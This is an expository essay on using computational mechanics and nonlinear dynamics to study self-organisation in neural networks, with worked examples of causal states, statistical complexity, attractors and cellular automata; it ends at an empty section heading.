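# Computational mechanics and nonlinear dynamics as tools for studying self-organisation in neural networks

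## What is self-organisation, and what do these two frameworks offer for studying it?

Self-organisation is the growth of order in a system through the interactions of its own parts, without a leader, blueprint or outside controller. Birds form flocks, molecules form crystals, and some initially uniform chemical mixtures develop rotating spiral waves. Neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, may be another case, because their internal structure develops during training and no engineer specifies it. Two mathematical frameworks can help examine that possibility. Computational mechanics measures how much information about a process's past a predictor needs to forecast its future. Nonlinear dynamics describes how a system's state changes over time, where it settles, and how its behaviour changes when conditions change.

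The statistician Cosma Shalizi informally defines self-organisation as the tendency of a thing to grow more organised when left alone. His notebook *Self-Organization* (1997) traces the idea to Descartes, who suggested that the ordinary laws of nature tend to produce order. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby brought the term into sustained use in 1947, applying it to machines that could change their own organisation. In a database of dissertation abstracts, Shalizi found only four uses of the term from before 1970 and 593 from 1991 to 2000.

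By 1962 Ashby had concluded that, strictly speaking, nothing organises itself. He defined a system's organisation as the rule that determines its next state from its present one. If the rule seems to change as the state changes, a fuller, unchanging rule covers both cases. If an outside input changes the rule, the system has not organised itself. If the source of that input is counted as part of the system, the whole again follows a single fixed rule. Shalizi sets out this argument in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, but doubts that most people mean this by "organisation". They usually mean structure in the behaviour that a rule produces, which can grow while the rule stays the same, as when chemical spirals form under unchanging laws of chemistry.

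Gershenson (2024), in *Self-Organizing Systems*, regards self-organisation as a way for an observer to describe a system rather than a property of the system. In an example he borrows from the cyberneticist Stafford Beer, ice cream taken from the freezer becomes more disordered in the physicist's sense as it warms, but it also gets closer to the consistency that makes it good to eat. Anyone who claims that a system organises itself therefore needs to state where the system's boundary lies and how organisation is measured.

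### Why a trained network is a candidate

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Engineers choose the arrangement of the units, the training data and a loss, which is a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. An algorithm then sets the weights. The basic algorithm is gradient descent, which repeats the update

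θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ).

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, and ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each update moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η sets the size of that step.

A recurrent network takes in a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (Vecoven, Ernst and Drion, 2020) gives the standard update as hₜ = g(Uxₜ + Whₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the current input, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, g is a fixed nonlinear function, and U and W are matrices of weights that stay the same at every step.

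A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps one vector, called the residual stream, at each token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to the vectors, so x becomes x + f(x), with a different f in each layer. One part of the update, attention, brings in information from earlier positions, and the other part processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

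This training procedure doesn't specify what the internal vectors should represent. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, and many different internal arrangements can produce the same outputs. Any order that researchers find inside a trained network was therefore not built in by hand, which is the argument for calling it self-organised.

The case against calling a language model's training self-organisation is that the order may come from the data. A crystal's surroundings contain no pattern for it to copy, whereas a language model trains on a vast amount of highly structured text, and the loss compares every prediction with that text. Shalizi's notebook lists learning, along with the development of embryos, among the cases in which he cannot yet tell self-organisation from organisation by something else. Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger (2004), in *Quantifying Self-Organization with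 Optimal Predictors*, propose a formal criterion, a rise in complexity that comes from inside the system, but state that they lack a way to work out how much of a rise is due to structured input. Ashby's dilemma also applies. If the system is the network alone, outside data drive the change in its weights. If it also includes the data and the training algorithm, one fixed rule governs everything and much of the order was present at the start.

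### Four kinds of time

How a network changes over time depends on which kind of time we mean. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes a language model as three repeated maps, one over layers, one over training steps and one over generated tokens. Recurrent networks add a fourth kind of time, the steps through an input sequence.

| Kind of time | What happens in one step | What changes | What stays fixed |
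|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent steps | The network takes in the next input | Hidden state | Weights |
| Layers | One layer adds its update | Residual stream | Weights and input text |
| Training steps | The algorithm adjusts the weights | Weights | Design of the network |
| Generated tokens | The model picks a token and appends it to the text | Text so far | Weights |

These processes are nested. Producing one token takes a full pass through the layers, and a training step changes the map that both of those processes use. Textbook theory fits some of them better than others. It best fits a recurrent network under constant input, which applies the same rule for as many steps as the experimenter likes. A transformer has between 6 and about 100 layers, each with its own weights, so its vectors have no long-run behaviour to settle into, and Farid concludes that concepts such as attractors need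 to be redefined for a finite number of steps. Generated text grows by one token at each step, so it never returns to an earlier state. When a model repeats a phrase endlessly, only the most recent tokens form a loop.

Order that forms in a network's weights during training is a different phenomenon from order that forms in its hidden state while the weights are fixed, so evidence of self-organisation in one is not evidence of it in the other.

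### How states move: a network with one unit

The smallest recurrent network has one unit, one weight w and no input. Its state is a single number h, and each step replaces h with tanh(wh). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that passes through 0 with slope 1 and flattens towards −1 and +1. A system's state space is the set of all states it could be in. For this network it is a segment of a line, while the state space of a thousand-unit network has a thousand dimensions. A trajectory is the sequence of states from a given starting point.

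With w = 0.5 and a start at 0.8, the trajectory runs 0.8, 0.38, 0.19, 0.09, 0.05 and on towards 0. Zero is a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged. It is also stable, meaning that the state returns to it after a small push. Stability depends on the slope of the map at the fixed point, because each step multiplies a small displacement by roughly that slope. For this unit, the slope at a fixed point h is w(1 − h²), which equals w at h = 0, so with w = 0.5 small displacements roughly halve at every step. In larger networks, a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, replaces the single slope, and a fixed point is stable if all the matrix's eigenvalues (its stretching factors) have size below 1.

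When w = 1.5, zero is still a fixed point, but the slope there is 1.5, so small displacements grow. From 0.1 the state climbs through 0.15, 0.22, 0.32, 0.44 and 0.58 and settles near 0.859. This point is stable because the slope there is about 0.39. By symmetry, there is a second stable point near −0.859. Both points are attractors. An attractor is a state or set of states towards which nearby trajectories move, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. The positive numbers form one basin, the negative numbers form the other, and the unstable point 0 is the border between them.

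Between these two weights, the number of attractors changes from one to two. A qualitative change like this is called a bifurcation, and this one happens at exactly w = 1. It is known as a pitchfork bifurcation because a plot of the fixed points against w shows one line splitting into three prongs. The change can be small at first. At w = 1.01, the new stable points lie only about 0.17 on either side of zero, and they move apart as w grows.

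Two attractors can act as a memory that an input can change. With a constant input b, the update becomes tanh(wh + b). *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (2024) proves that this map has a single fixed point whenever w lies between 0 and 1. When w is above 1, the map can have one, two or three fixed points, depending on the input. For w = 1.5, both stable points remain until the input's magnitude exceeds about 0.21, when one of them merges with the unstable point and disappears. If the state starts at −0.859 and an input of 0.3 switches on, the state rises and crosses zero at the ninth step. If the input then stops, the state continues to +0.859 and stays there, but if the input stops after only five steps, the state returns to −0.859.

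This mechanism is useful in practice. Vecoven and colleagues built a recurrent unit whose feedback strength, the counterpart of w, can rise above or fall below 1 as inputs arrive. They trained networks to report the first number in a long random sequence after the sequence had ended. With a length setting of 300, their networks reached a mean squared error of 0.0013. Two widely used designs, the gated recurrent unit and the long short-term memory network, scored 0.67 and 1.0, and a network that always answered zero would score about 1. At 600, the basic version's error rose to 0.16, while a variant in which units also adjust one another's feedback had an error of 0.0005. The task favours units that can hold a value indefinitely, so these results show what the mechanism is good for but give little evidence of how often ordinary networks come to use it.

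An attractor can be a single point or a repeating sequence of states, called a limit cycle. With w = −1.5, the same unit settles into a simple limit cycle, alternating between +0.859 and −0.859. A single tanh unit can't do anything more complicated, but some other systems are chaotic. Their trajectories stay within bounds but never settle into a repeating pattern, and tiny differences between two starting points grow exponentially.

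The Lyapunov exponent measures that growth. For a one-variable map, it is the long-run average of the natural logarithm of the absolute value of the map's slope along a trajectory. The exponent is ln 0.5, or −0.69, for trajectories that settle at 0 when w = 0.5, and about −0.93 for those that settle at ±0.859 when w = 1.5. Negative values mean that neighbouring trajectories converge. The logistic map u → 4u(1 − u) has an exponent of +0.69 for almost every starting point, so a small difference doubles at each step on average. An error of one part in a million grows to the size of the whole state space in about twenty steps.

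Neuroscientists have long used this vocabulary. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe, 2025) describes how the field treats a computation in the brain as a trajectory whose course depends on the geometry of the state space.

### How much there is to know: a coin

The other framework rests on information theory, where entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If the outcomes of a random variable X have probabilities p, its entropy is H[X] = −Σ p log₂ p, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out the result. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits.

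Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Shalizi, in *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, defines it as I[X;Y] = H[X] − H[X|Y], where H[X] is the uncertainty about X and H[X|Y] is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose someone lays a coin on a table and, at each step, turns it over with probability 0.1. An observer who has not seen the coin before has 1 bit of uncertainty about which side is up. Seeing the previous side reduces this to 0.47 bits, and also knowing earlier sides does not reduce it any more. The mutual information between successive sides is therefore 0.53 bits.

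How unpredictable a sequence is and how much memory is needed to predict it are separate properties. Independent tosses of a fair coin are maximally unpredictable, and knowing the past tosses doesn't help predict the next one. A sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails is perfectly predictable, but only if the predictor retains one bit, the last face.

Information theory also describes the usual loss of a language model. The loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token (in practice, the logarithm often has a different base). This average equals the true uncertainty about the next token plus a penalty for any difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Lowering the loss on new text therefore means moving closer to the true probabilities, which requires the network to use whatever in the earlier text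 helps predict what comes next.

### What each framework contributes

A sequence might start with A or B, with equal probability, followed by blanks. After each blank, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the first letter appears again and ends the sequence. During the blanks, an ideal predictor needs to store only one bit, which records the first letter. It doesn't need to count the blanks, because the chance of the sequence ending is the same after each one.

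Computational mechanics draws conclusions of this kind from the probabilities of the sequence alone, and they hold for every possible predictor, whether it is a transformer, a recurrent network or a brain. The framework groups together pasts that lead to the same forecast. Its central measure, statistical complexity, is the information needed to identify the current past's group.

Nonlinear dynamics describes how a particular device retains the bit. A unit with w = 1.5 can hold it by resting at one of two attractors. A unit with w = −1.5 can hold it in the timing of its oscillation, which is positive on even steps for A and on odd steps for B. A unit with w = 0.5 cannot hold it for long, because after twenty steps the difference between the two cases has shrunk to about a millionth of its original size, and even very slight noise will obscure it. Quite different dynamics can therefore meet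 the same memory requirement. Conversely, finding two attractors shows that a unit can store a bit, but not whether the stored bit affects what comes next.

The example also makes the puzzle about the word "self" more concrete. Suppose gradient descent on such sequences moves w from 0.5 to 1.5. The network passes through a bifurcation and gains a memory that no engineer put there. The larger weight lowers the loss only because the sequences contain a letter to recall. But the pair of fixed points at ±0.859 comes from the unit's activation function and its feedback on itself, not from the sequences.

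## How does computational mechanics measure the structure of a process?

A process is a source of symbol sequences together with the probability of each sequence. Computational mechanics measures a process's structure by the amount of memory needed to predict it optimally. This was one bit for the letter followed by blanks.

Shalizi (2003), in *Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks*, traces the central idea to the physicist Peter Grassberger, who proposed in 1986 that a system's complexity is the smallest amount of information about its state that allows optimal prediction. Grassberger called this quantity forecasting complexity. In 1989 two other physicists, James Crutchfield and Karl Young, published it as statistical complexity and named the corresponding predictor the epsilon-machine. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics*, published in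 a journal in 2001, that this predictor is the smallest possible one and the only one of its size.

The credit is still in dispute. Grassberger (2017), in *Comment on "Inferring Statistical Complexity"*, maintains that both the quantity and the machines were already in his 1986 paper under other names. In a note added in 2018 to *Some comments on computational mechanics, complexity measures, and all that* (2017), he quotes Crutchfield's reply that such criticisms are "groundless" and objects that the reply identified no technical fault. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026), in *Generative Sequence Modeling for Infinite Memory Processes via Predictive States*, list several independent inventions of the idea, including earlier ones by the philosopher Wesley Salmon and the mathematician Frank Knight in the 1970s.

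### Sorting pasts by their futures

Suppose a process is stationary, so that its probabilities do not change over time, and cut one of its sequences at the present moment. Two pasts are equivalent if

P(future | past 1) = P(future | past 2) for every possible future.

A causal state is a set of all the pasts that are equivalent to one another. Shalizi and Shalizi leave open whether these states are causes in the strong sense in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, and keep the term because the alternatives are more awkward.

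Each new symbol extends the past and leads from one causal state to the next, which may be the same one. The causal states and the probabilities of these transitions make up the epsilon-machine. It has a property called unifilarity, which means that the current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state. This is because two pasts in the same state give the same probabilities for every future, including all those that begin with a particular symbol. If that symbol follows both pasts, the forecasts therefore remain identical, and both pasts lead to the same next state. Anyone who knows the current state can then work out each later state from the symbols that follow. Older papers call this property determinism, although the symbols themselves may be random.

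Three numbers summarise the machine. Statistical complexity is the entropy of the causal states,

C = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

where p(s) is the fraction of time that the process spends in state s. The entropy rate, h, is the uncertainty per symbol that remains however much of the past is known, and it equals the uncertainty about the next symbol given the causal state. Excess entropy is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future, E = I[past; future].

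A fair coin has a single causal state, because every past leads to the same forecast. Its complexity is 0 bits and its entropy rate is 1 bit. A sequence that alternates between heads and tails has two causal states, one after heads and one after tails, so its complexity is 1 bit and its entropy rate is 0. Heads make up half of both sequences, so counting heads does not distinguish them. In *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?*, Aguilar (2026) describes the same difficulty in physics. Without an external field, a paramagnet and an antiferromagnet both have zero magnetisation, although the atomic magnets point at random in the paramagnet and alternate in the antiferromagnet.

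Statistical complexity also differs from Kolmogorov–Chaitin complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given sequence exactly. No general procedure can compute this length. It is greatest for random coin tosses, so Shalizi and Crutchfield regard it as a measure of randomness rather than structure.

The coin that someone turns over with probability 0.1 at each step has both structure and randomness. Its two causal states are the two faces, so a predictor has to store one bit (C), although that bit carries only 0.53 bits of information about the future (E). For any process, E cannot exceed C, because the causal state contains all the information that the past carries about the future. Crutchfield (2025), in *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts*, calls the difference C − E the crypticity of a process.

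### Why no smaller summary works

The main theorem compares the causal states with every other way of summarising the past. A summary here is any rule that gives each past a label, and the predictor sees only that label. For example, the rule might keep the last three symbols or count the zeros.

A summary of the past cannot contain more information about the future than the past itself. The causal states contain as much as the past does, because all the pasts in a state lead to the same forecast. They are therefore a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything relevant to the prediction.

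Any other summary that also loses nothing must give different labels to pasts with different forecasts. If two such pasts shared a label, the forecast for that label would be a blend of two different distributions, and a blend is more uncertain than its parts are on average. All the pasts with a given label therefore lie inside one causal state, so the label determines the causal state. A quantity determined by the label cannot have more entropy than the label does, so the other summary takes at least C bits to store, which makes the causal states minimal.

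Uniqueness follows from the case where the two entropies are equal. The label then has no information left over once the causal state is known, so each determines the other, and the two summaries differ only in the names of their states. (They may also disagree about pasts that have zero probability.)

Grassberger objects that in some simple models the nodes of the machine overlap, so one trajectory belongs to several of them, and that this undermines several of the proofs. The objection does not apply to causal states defined as sets of equivalent infinite pasts, because an equivalence relation always divides a set into non-overlapping parts. It may still matter for machines built from finite strings, because a finite string often does not determine which state a process is in.

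The theorem holds for predictors that must forecast futures of every length. A predictor that forecasts only the next symbol could sometimes use fewer states. The proofs also assume discrete symbols, discrete time, a stationary process and exact knowledge of its probabilities.

### An example: zero, one, random

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the theory with the Zero-One-Random process, which emits a 0, a 1 and then a random bit, over and over. In the sequence 011010011, for example, the third, sixth and ninth symbols are random.

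A hidden Markov model (HMM) moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each move. An HMM with three states can produce this process. In S0 it emits 0 and moves to S1. In S1 it emits 1 and moves to SR, where it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to S0. An observer who has seen a long stretch of symbols knows the position in the cycle, and each position gives different probabilities for the symbols that follow, so these three states are also the causal states. They occur equally often, so the complexity is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. One symbol in three is a random bit, so the entropy rate is ⅓ bit per symbol.

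An observer who has just started watching does not know the position, but can summarise what they do know as a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states given the symbols so far. The observer updates this belief state using one matrix, T⁽ˣ⁾, for each symbol x. The entry in row i and column j of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the generator, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. With the states ordered S0, S1, SR, the rows are as follows.

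| Current state | Row of T⁽⁰⁾ | Row of T⁽¹⁾ |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| S1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| SR | (½, 0, 0) | (½, 0, 0) |

If the current belief is the row vector η and the next symbol is x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

This update is Bayes' rule in matrix form. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries in ηT⁽ˣ⁾. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The denominator is also the probability the observer should have given to x before seeing it.

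The starting belief is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). If the first symbol is 0, multiplying by T⁽⁰⁾ gives (⅙, ⅓, 0), and dividing by the sum, ½, gives (⅓, ⅔, 0). The generator cannot be in SR, because it enters SR only after emitting a 1. It is more likely to be in S1 than in S0, because S0, which leads to S1, always emits a 0, while SR, which leads to S0, does so only half the time. If the next symbol is 1, multiplying by T⁽¹⁾ gives (0, 0, ⅔), which becomes (0, 0, 1) after dividing by the sum, so the observer is certain that the generator is in SR.

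An observer can need one more symbol to be certain of the state. The history 10 leads to the belief (½, ½, 0), because the 0 may have been the random bit or the fixed 0 that follows it. The next symbol resolves the uncertainty. The process has seven belief states, four with some uncertainty and three with none. The belief states and the transitions between them form the mixed-state presentation. The observer is in an uncertain state only at the beginning, so those four states do not count towards the complexity of 1.585 bits.

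After 01 the belief is (0, 0, 1), and after 10 it is (½, ½, 0). Under both beliefs, as under the starting belief, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, and is 1 with probability ¾ in the second. Shai and colleagues use these cases to show that a belief state contains more than a prediction of the next token.

A predictor that is judged only on the next symbol must still keep 01 and 10 apart if it carries a summary forward from step to step. If it merged the two histories, it would have the same summary after 010 as after 100, but the next symbol is certain to be 0 after 010 and 1 after 100. Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield give the general result in *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*. If a set of states gives optimal forecasts of the next symbol, and the current state and the new symbol always determine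 the next state, then the states give optimal forecasts of the whole future. The proof works by forecasting one symbol, updating the state, forecasting the next symbol, and so on. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi extend the result to continuous-valued observations.

### Why prediction can take more states than generation

In the Zero-One-Random process, the generator and the long-run predictor have the same three states, but in other processes their states can differ. One example is a process whose generator has two hidden states, A and B. In A, the generator always emits 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In B, it either emits 1 and stays, or emits 0 and returns to A, with equal probability.

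After seeing a 0, the observer knows that the generator is in A. The probability of A then falls to ½ after one 1, ⅓ after two and ¼ after three. After n ones, it is 1/(n + 1), and the chance that the next symbol is 0 is n/(2(n + 1)). Because that chance is different for every n, the optimal predictor has to count the ones since the last 0, and the process has infinitely many causal states.

The generator is not unifilar, because when it emits a 1 from state A, the symbol does not determine its next state. A predictor has only the symbols, so it must use them to assign probabilities to the generator's possible states, and there is no general limit on how many different sets of probabilities can arise. Specifying the generator's state takes 1 bit, but specifying the predictor's takes 2.71 bits. The minimality theorem still holds because it covers only summaries that can be computed from the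 past, and the generator's hidden state cannot be.

The table compares the examples so far.

| Process | Causal states | Complexity C (bits) | Entropy rate h (bits per symbol) | Excess entropy E (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternating faces | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin turned over with probability 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Zero-One-Random | 3 | 1.585 | 0.33 | 1.585 |
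| Two-state generator A and B | Infinitely many | 2.71 | 0.68 | 0.15 |

In the last row, the predictor stores 2.71 bits to gain only 0.15 bits of information about the future. A predictor that stopped counting at three or four ones would be almost as accurate and much smaller, so a network with limited memory might reasonably use such an approximation.

With more hidden states, the set of beliefs can be far more intricate. The beliefs of the three-state Mess3 process, for example, form a fractal. Even simple components can produce an infinite set of beliefs. Crutchfield studies sources that pick one of several component processes at the start and then keep to it, such as a source that chooses between two biased coins. Each coin alone has a complexity of zero, but an observer who does not know which coin is in use has to keep a running tally of heads and tails, which can take infinitely many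 values.

### Recovering the machine from data

So far we have assumed that the probabilities are known, but with real data an observer has only a finite sequence and must estimate the states from it. Shalizi and Shalizi describe the best-known method, Causal-State Splitting Reconstruction (CSSR). It starts with a single state, as if the data were independent tosses, and adds states only when they are needed to fit the data.

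The algorithm examines progressively longer strings of recent symbols. For each string, it tests statistically whether the next symbol has the same distribution as it does for the state to which the shorter string belongs. If so, the longer string joins that state. If not, the algorithm searches for another existing state with a matching distribution, and creates a new state only if it finds none. In its last phase, it discards states that occur only at the start and splits the others until each state and symbol lead to a single next state.

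One test case for CSSR was the Even Process, in which Bs always come in even-length runs between As. From state 1, the process emits A and stays, or emits B and moves to state 2, with equal probability. From state 2, it always emits B and returns to state 1. The chance of a B is ½ after A but 1 after AB, so A and AB belong to different states. After ABB it is ½ again, so ABB belongs to the same state as A. Two states are enough for optimal prediction, but no fixed number of recent symbols is, because a run of Bs can be longer than any fixed window. In simulations, CSSR recovered the right number of states and the right transitions.

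Shalizi and Shalizi report a proof that the algorithm finds the true states as the amount of data grows, provided that there are finitely many states and each has some finite string that identifies it. Once the states are right, the error in the predicted probabilities shrinks as N^(−1/2), where N is the number of symbols, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

The amount of data sets a stricter limit on the length of the strings. For N symbols from a process with entropy rate h, probability estimates for strings of length L do not converge if L is as large as log N / h. With an entropy rate of 1 bit, a million symbols support strings of up to about 20 symbols, and strings of 40 require a trillion. If the process has a state that only longer strings can identify, the data are insufficient to find it. Computing time is less of an obstacle when the strings are short. *The Computational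 Structure of Spike Trains* (2010), which applies CSSR to the firing of neurons, reports that CSSR can process a million symbols in under a minute. In the worst case, however, the running time grows exponentially with the maximum string length.

Grassberger is sceptical of the whole approach. In a 2017 comment, he wrote that nobody in the field had tried to infer complexity from measured data and that the problem remained unsolved. In *On three papers by Jurgens & Crutchfield* (2024), he allows one exception, a 2014 method that had treated only extremely simple models. He overlooks CSSR, which has been used on recordings of neurons. However, CSSR's guarantees do not cover processes with infinitely many causal states, such as the one produced by the two-state generator above, so his caution is justified for those processes.

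*Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries* (Wieczyński, 2026) gives a string length that is long enough for exact string probabilities to distinguish two ε-machines. The result applies to machines with finitely many states and at least one finite string that reveals the current state with certainty. Let a be a string length sufficient to reveal every state of one machine, using the best string for each state, and let b be the same for the other machine. Let d be a number of future symbols sufficient to tell apart any two states within either machine. If the two machines give the same probabilities to all strings of length a + b + d + 1, they are identical except for the names of their states.

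In the Even Process, A reveals state 1 and AB reveals state 2, so a is 2. A single symbol separates the states, because A can occur only from state 1, so d is 1. Comparing this machine with another that has the same a and d therefore takes strings of six symbols. The new bound is no improvement for machines this small, since a classical bound, one less than the total number of states in the two machines, requires only three symbols here. The new bound is better when a machine has many states that short strings can reveal. Wieczyński studies a family of binary processes in which the last m symbols determine the state, giving 2ᵐ states. The classical bound is then 2ᵐ⁺¹ − 1 and the new one is 2m + 2. With m = 10, these are 2,047 and 22 symbols.

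The difference determines whether the comparison is feasible. If the entropy rate is close to 1 bit, estimating the probabilities of 22-symbol strings takes more than about four million symbols of data, while no conceivable data set would be enough for strings of 2,047 symbols. But the theorem assumes exact probabilities and does not give a way to estimate them.

Counting states doesn't work when there are infinitely many, but a predictor may still be able to describe each one with a few numbers. In the two-state example, describing a belief takes only one number, the probability of A. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi study processes of this kind, in which the relevant past may be unlimited in length but can be summarised by a p-dimensional state that each new observation updates. They prove that 2p + 1 averages are enough to identify the states. Each average is the expected value of a randomly chosen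 wave-like function of the next few observations, given the past. The proof requires that the set of possible states has a reasonably simple shape and that different states imply different distributions over those next few observations.

Their method trains a recurrent network to estimate the averages and a second network to convert them into a distribution for the next observation. According to their theory, the estimates converge faster when p is small, so the amount of data needed depends on the dimension of the state rather than on how far back the memory reaches. The hidden states of an ordinary recurrent model generally cannot be identified from data, but predictive states have a fixed meaning in terms of future observations, so researchers can use them as common coordinates to compare different networks or different training runs of the same network.

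## Can self-organisation be measured in a neural system?

Statistical complexity makes it possible to put a number on self-organisation. In 2004, Shalizi and colleagues proposed that a system has organised itself between times t₁ and t₂ if its statistical complexity rose,

ΔC = C(t₂) − C(t₁) > 0,

and outside agents did not cause all of the rise. Researchers can check for a rise by estimating C at both times. Finding out where the rise came from is harder, particularly for a neural network that learns from structured data.

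### Why falling entropy is a poor measure

An older approach is to look for a spontaneous fall in thermodynamic entropy, which measures how mixed up a system is at the microscopic level. Shalizi and colleagues reject it because entropy has no necessary connection to organisation. At low temperatures, nearly all the atoms in a simple magnet point the same way, so the magnet has very low entropy but no discernible organisation. Living things are highly mixed up at the molecular level, yet they are the standard example of organised systems. Some biological structures even form because doing so increases entropy. Shalizi and Shalizi add in *Quantifying Self-Organization in Cyclic Cellular Automata* that entropy does not distinguish between kinds of organisation.

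Statistical complexity is zero for a completely uniform system and for one whose parts vary randomly and independently. If a random pattern became a single colour, its entropy would fall, but its complexity would be zero before and after.

Other definitions of self-organisation are still in use. *A Synthesis and a Practical Approach to Complex Systems*, by Brodu, describes two of them. Stuart Kauffman explains self-organisation by positive feedback loops, while Francis Heylighen equates it with growing correlation between a system's parts and therefore with falling entropy. Brodu notes that Heylighen's definition sometimes contradicts the complexity criterion, and concludes that nobody has yet found a definition that is both widely applicable and widely accepted. A rise in statistical complexity is therefore evidence of self-organisation in one specific sense, namely an increase in the memory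 needed for optimal prediction.

### Measuring complexity at each point in space

The causal states described so far belong to a single sequence of symbols, but a chemical mixture or a grid of cells has many positions, all changing at once. Treating each snapshot of the whole system as one symbol is impractical, because a grid of 300 by 300 cells, each with one of four colours, has 4⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible snapshots, far too many to sample.

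Shalizi and colleagues instead predict what happens around each point. They assume that influence spreads no faster than some maximum speed c. The past light cone of a point is the set of all earlier points that could have influenced it. For a point at position r and time t, these are the positions q and times u for which

u < t and |q − r| ≤ c(t − u).

The future light cone of a point is the set of later points that it could influence. Local causal states group the patterns in past cones by the future cones they predict, just as ordinary causal states group pasts by the futures they predict. C is the entropy of the local causal states, in bits per point.

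According to Shalizi and Shalizi, this local approach loses no predictive power, because the local states across a region together contain all the information the past provides about the region's future. Other shapes generally would not have this property.

To estimate C at a given moment, the researchers use a statistical test to group the past-cone patterns on the grid by the futures that follow them, much as CSSR does for strings. All cells follow the same rule, so they can be pooled, with each cell providing one sample. A single large grid therefore gives an estimate for every time step, even while the system is changing.

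### A test on cyclic cellular automata

Shalizi and colleagues tested the criterion on cyclic cellular automata, simple models of chemical mixtures that produce spiral waves. Each cell on a square grid has one of four colours, arranged in a cycle. At each step, a cell advances to the next colour if at least T of the surrounding cells already have that colour, and otherwise stays the same. All the cells update together, and the threshold T determines which kind of pattern develops.

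The experiment used grids of 300 by 300 cells with random starting colours, and 30 runs at each threshold. The light cones extended one step into the past and one into the future, and longer cones produced the same states.

| Threshold T | Long-run behaviour | Rank by complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local oscillation: cells cycle through the colours without forming large patterns | 4 |
| 2 | Rotating spiral waves spread over the whole grid | 1 |
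| 3 | "Turbulence": waves form, collide and disperse | 2 |
| 4 | Fixation: solid blocks of colour form and stop changing | 3 |

At every threshold, complexity rose from its starting level and then stayed roughly constant. With T = 3 it fell slightly before levelling off, because spirals began to form but broke up, leaving debris that hindered new ones. Shalizi and Shalizi had found the same overall pattern in a smaller experiment, with grids of 100 by 100 cells and 10 runs per threshold.

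Ashby's objection does not apply here, because the rule of each automaton stays fixed while the structure of its behaviour grows. The evidence for the measure is that it agrees with observers, who find spirals more organised than turbulence, and turbulence more organised than fixation. Observers cannot easily say whether fixation is more organised than local oscillation, so there is no independent check on how the measure orders these bottom two. The estimates grow with grid size, partly because small samples make complexity appear too low, so only grids of equal size can be compared fairly.

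These automata receive no input, so any rise in their complexity must come from inside. The experiment therefore could not test a method for separating internal causes from external ones.

### The problem of structured input

The same reasoning applies to a chemical mixture disturbed only by heat, because random jostling has no structure to pass on. It does not apply to a network that learns from text, because text is structured, and Shalizi and colleagues have no way to divide up ΔC for structured input.

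They suggest treating the question as one of causal inference, with the input as the treatment and ΔC as the outcome, much as a medical trial estimates the effect of a drug. Alternatively, researchers could replace the input with statistically similar noise and see how much ΔC changes.

The result of replacing the input with noise depends on how similar the noise is to the input. Suppose a network starts with no memory and learns to reproduce the Zero-One-Random process perfectly, so that its complexity rises from 0 to 1.585 bits. Half the process's symbols are 0s, so noise that preserves only this frequency is a series of fair coin tosses. A network that learns this noise perfectly stays at 0 bits. By this comparison, the structure of the input accounts for the entire rise.

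The noise could also preserve how often each pair of symbols occurs. In the Zero-One-Random process, 01 and 10 each make up a third of neighbouring pairs, while 00 and 11 each make up a sixth. The simplest noise with these frequencies is a coin turned over with probability ⅔ at each step. It has two causal states and a complexity of 1 bit, so replacing the input now reduces ΔC by only 0.585 bits. Noise that matches the process over strings of every length is the process itself, so using it leaves ΔC unchanged. The reduction for the same network is therefore 1.585, 0.585 or 0 bits, depending on which frequencies the noise preserves.

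Causal inference also has trouble separating causes that act jointly. The one-unit network's bit of memory depended on both the data and the unit's feedback. Removing either would remove the whole bit, so neither experiment would show what fraction each contributed. The criterion requires only that outside agents did not cause *all* of the rise. Almost every network that learns something will therefore pass if a joint effect counts as partly internal, and almost none will if it counts as external.

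### Spike trains and their stimuli

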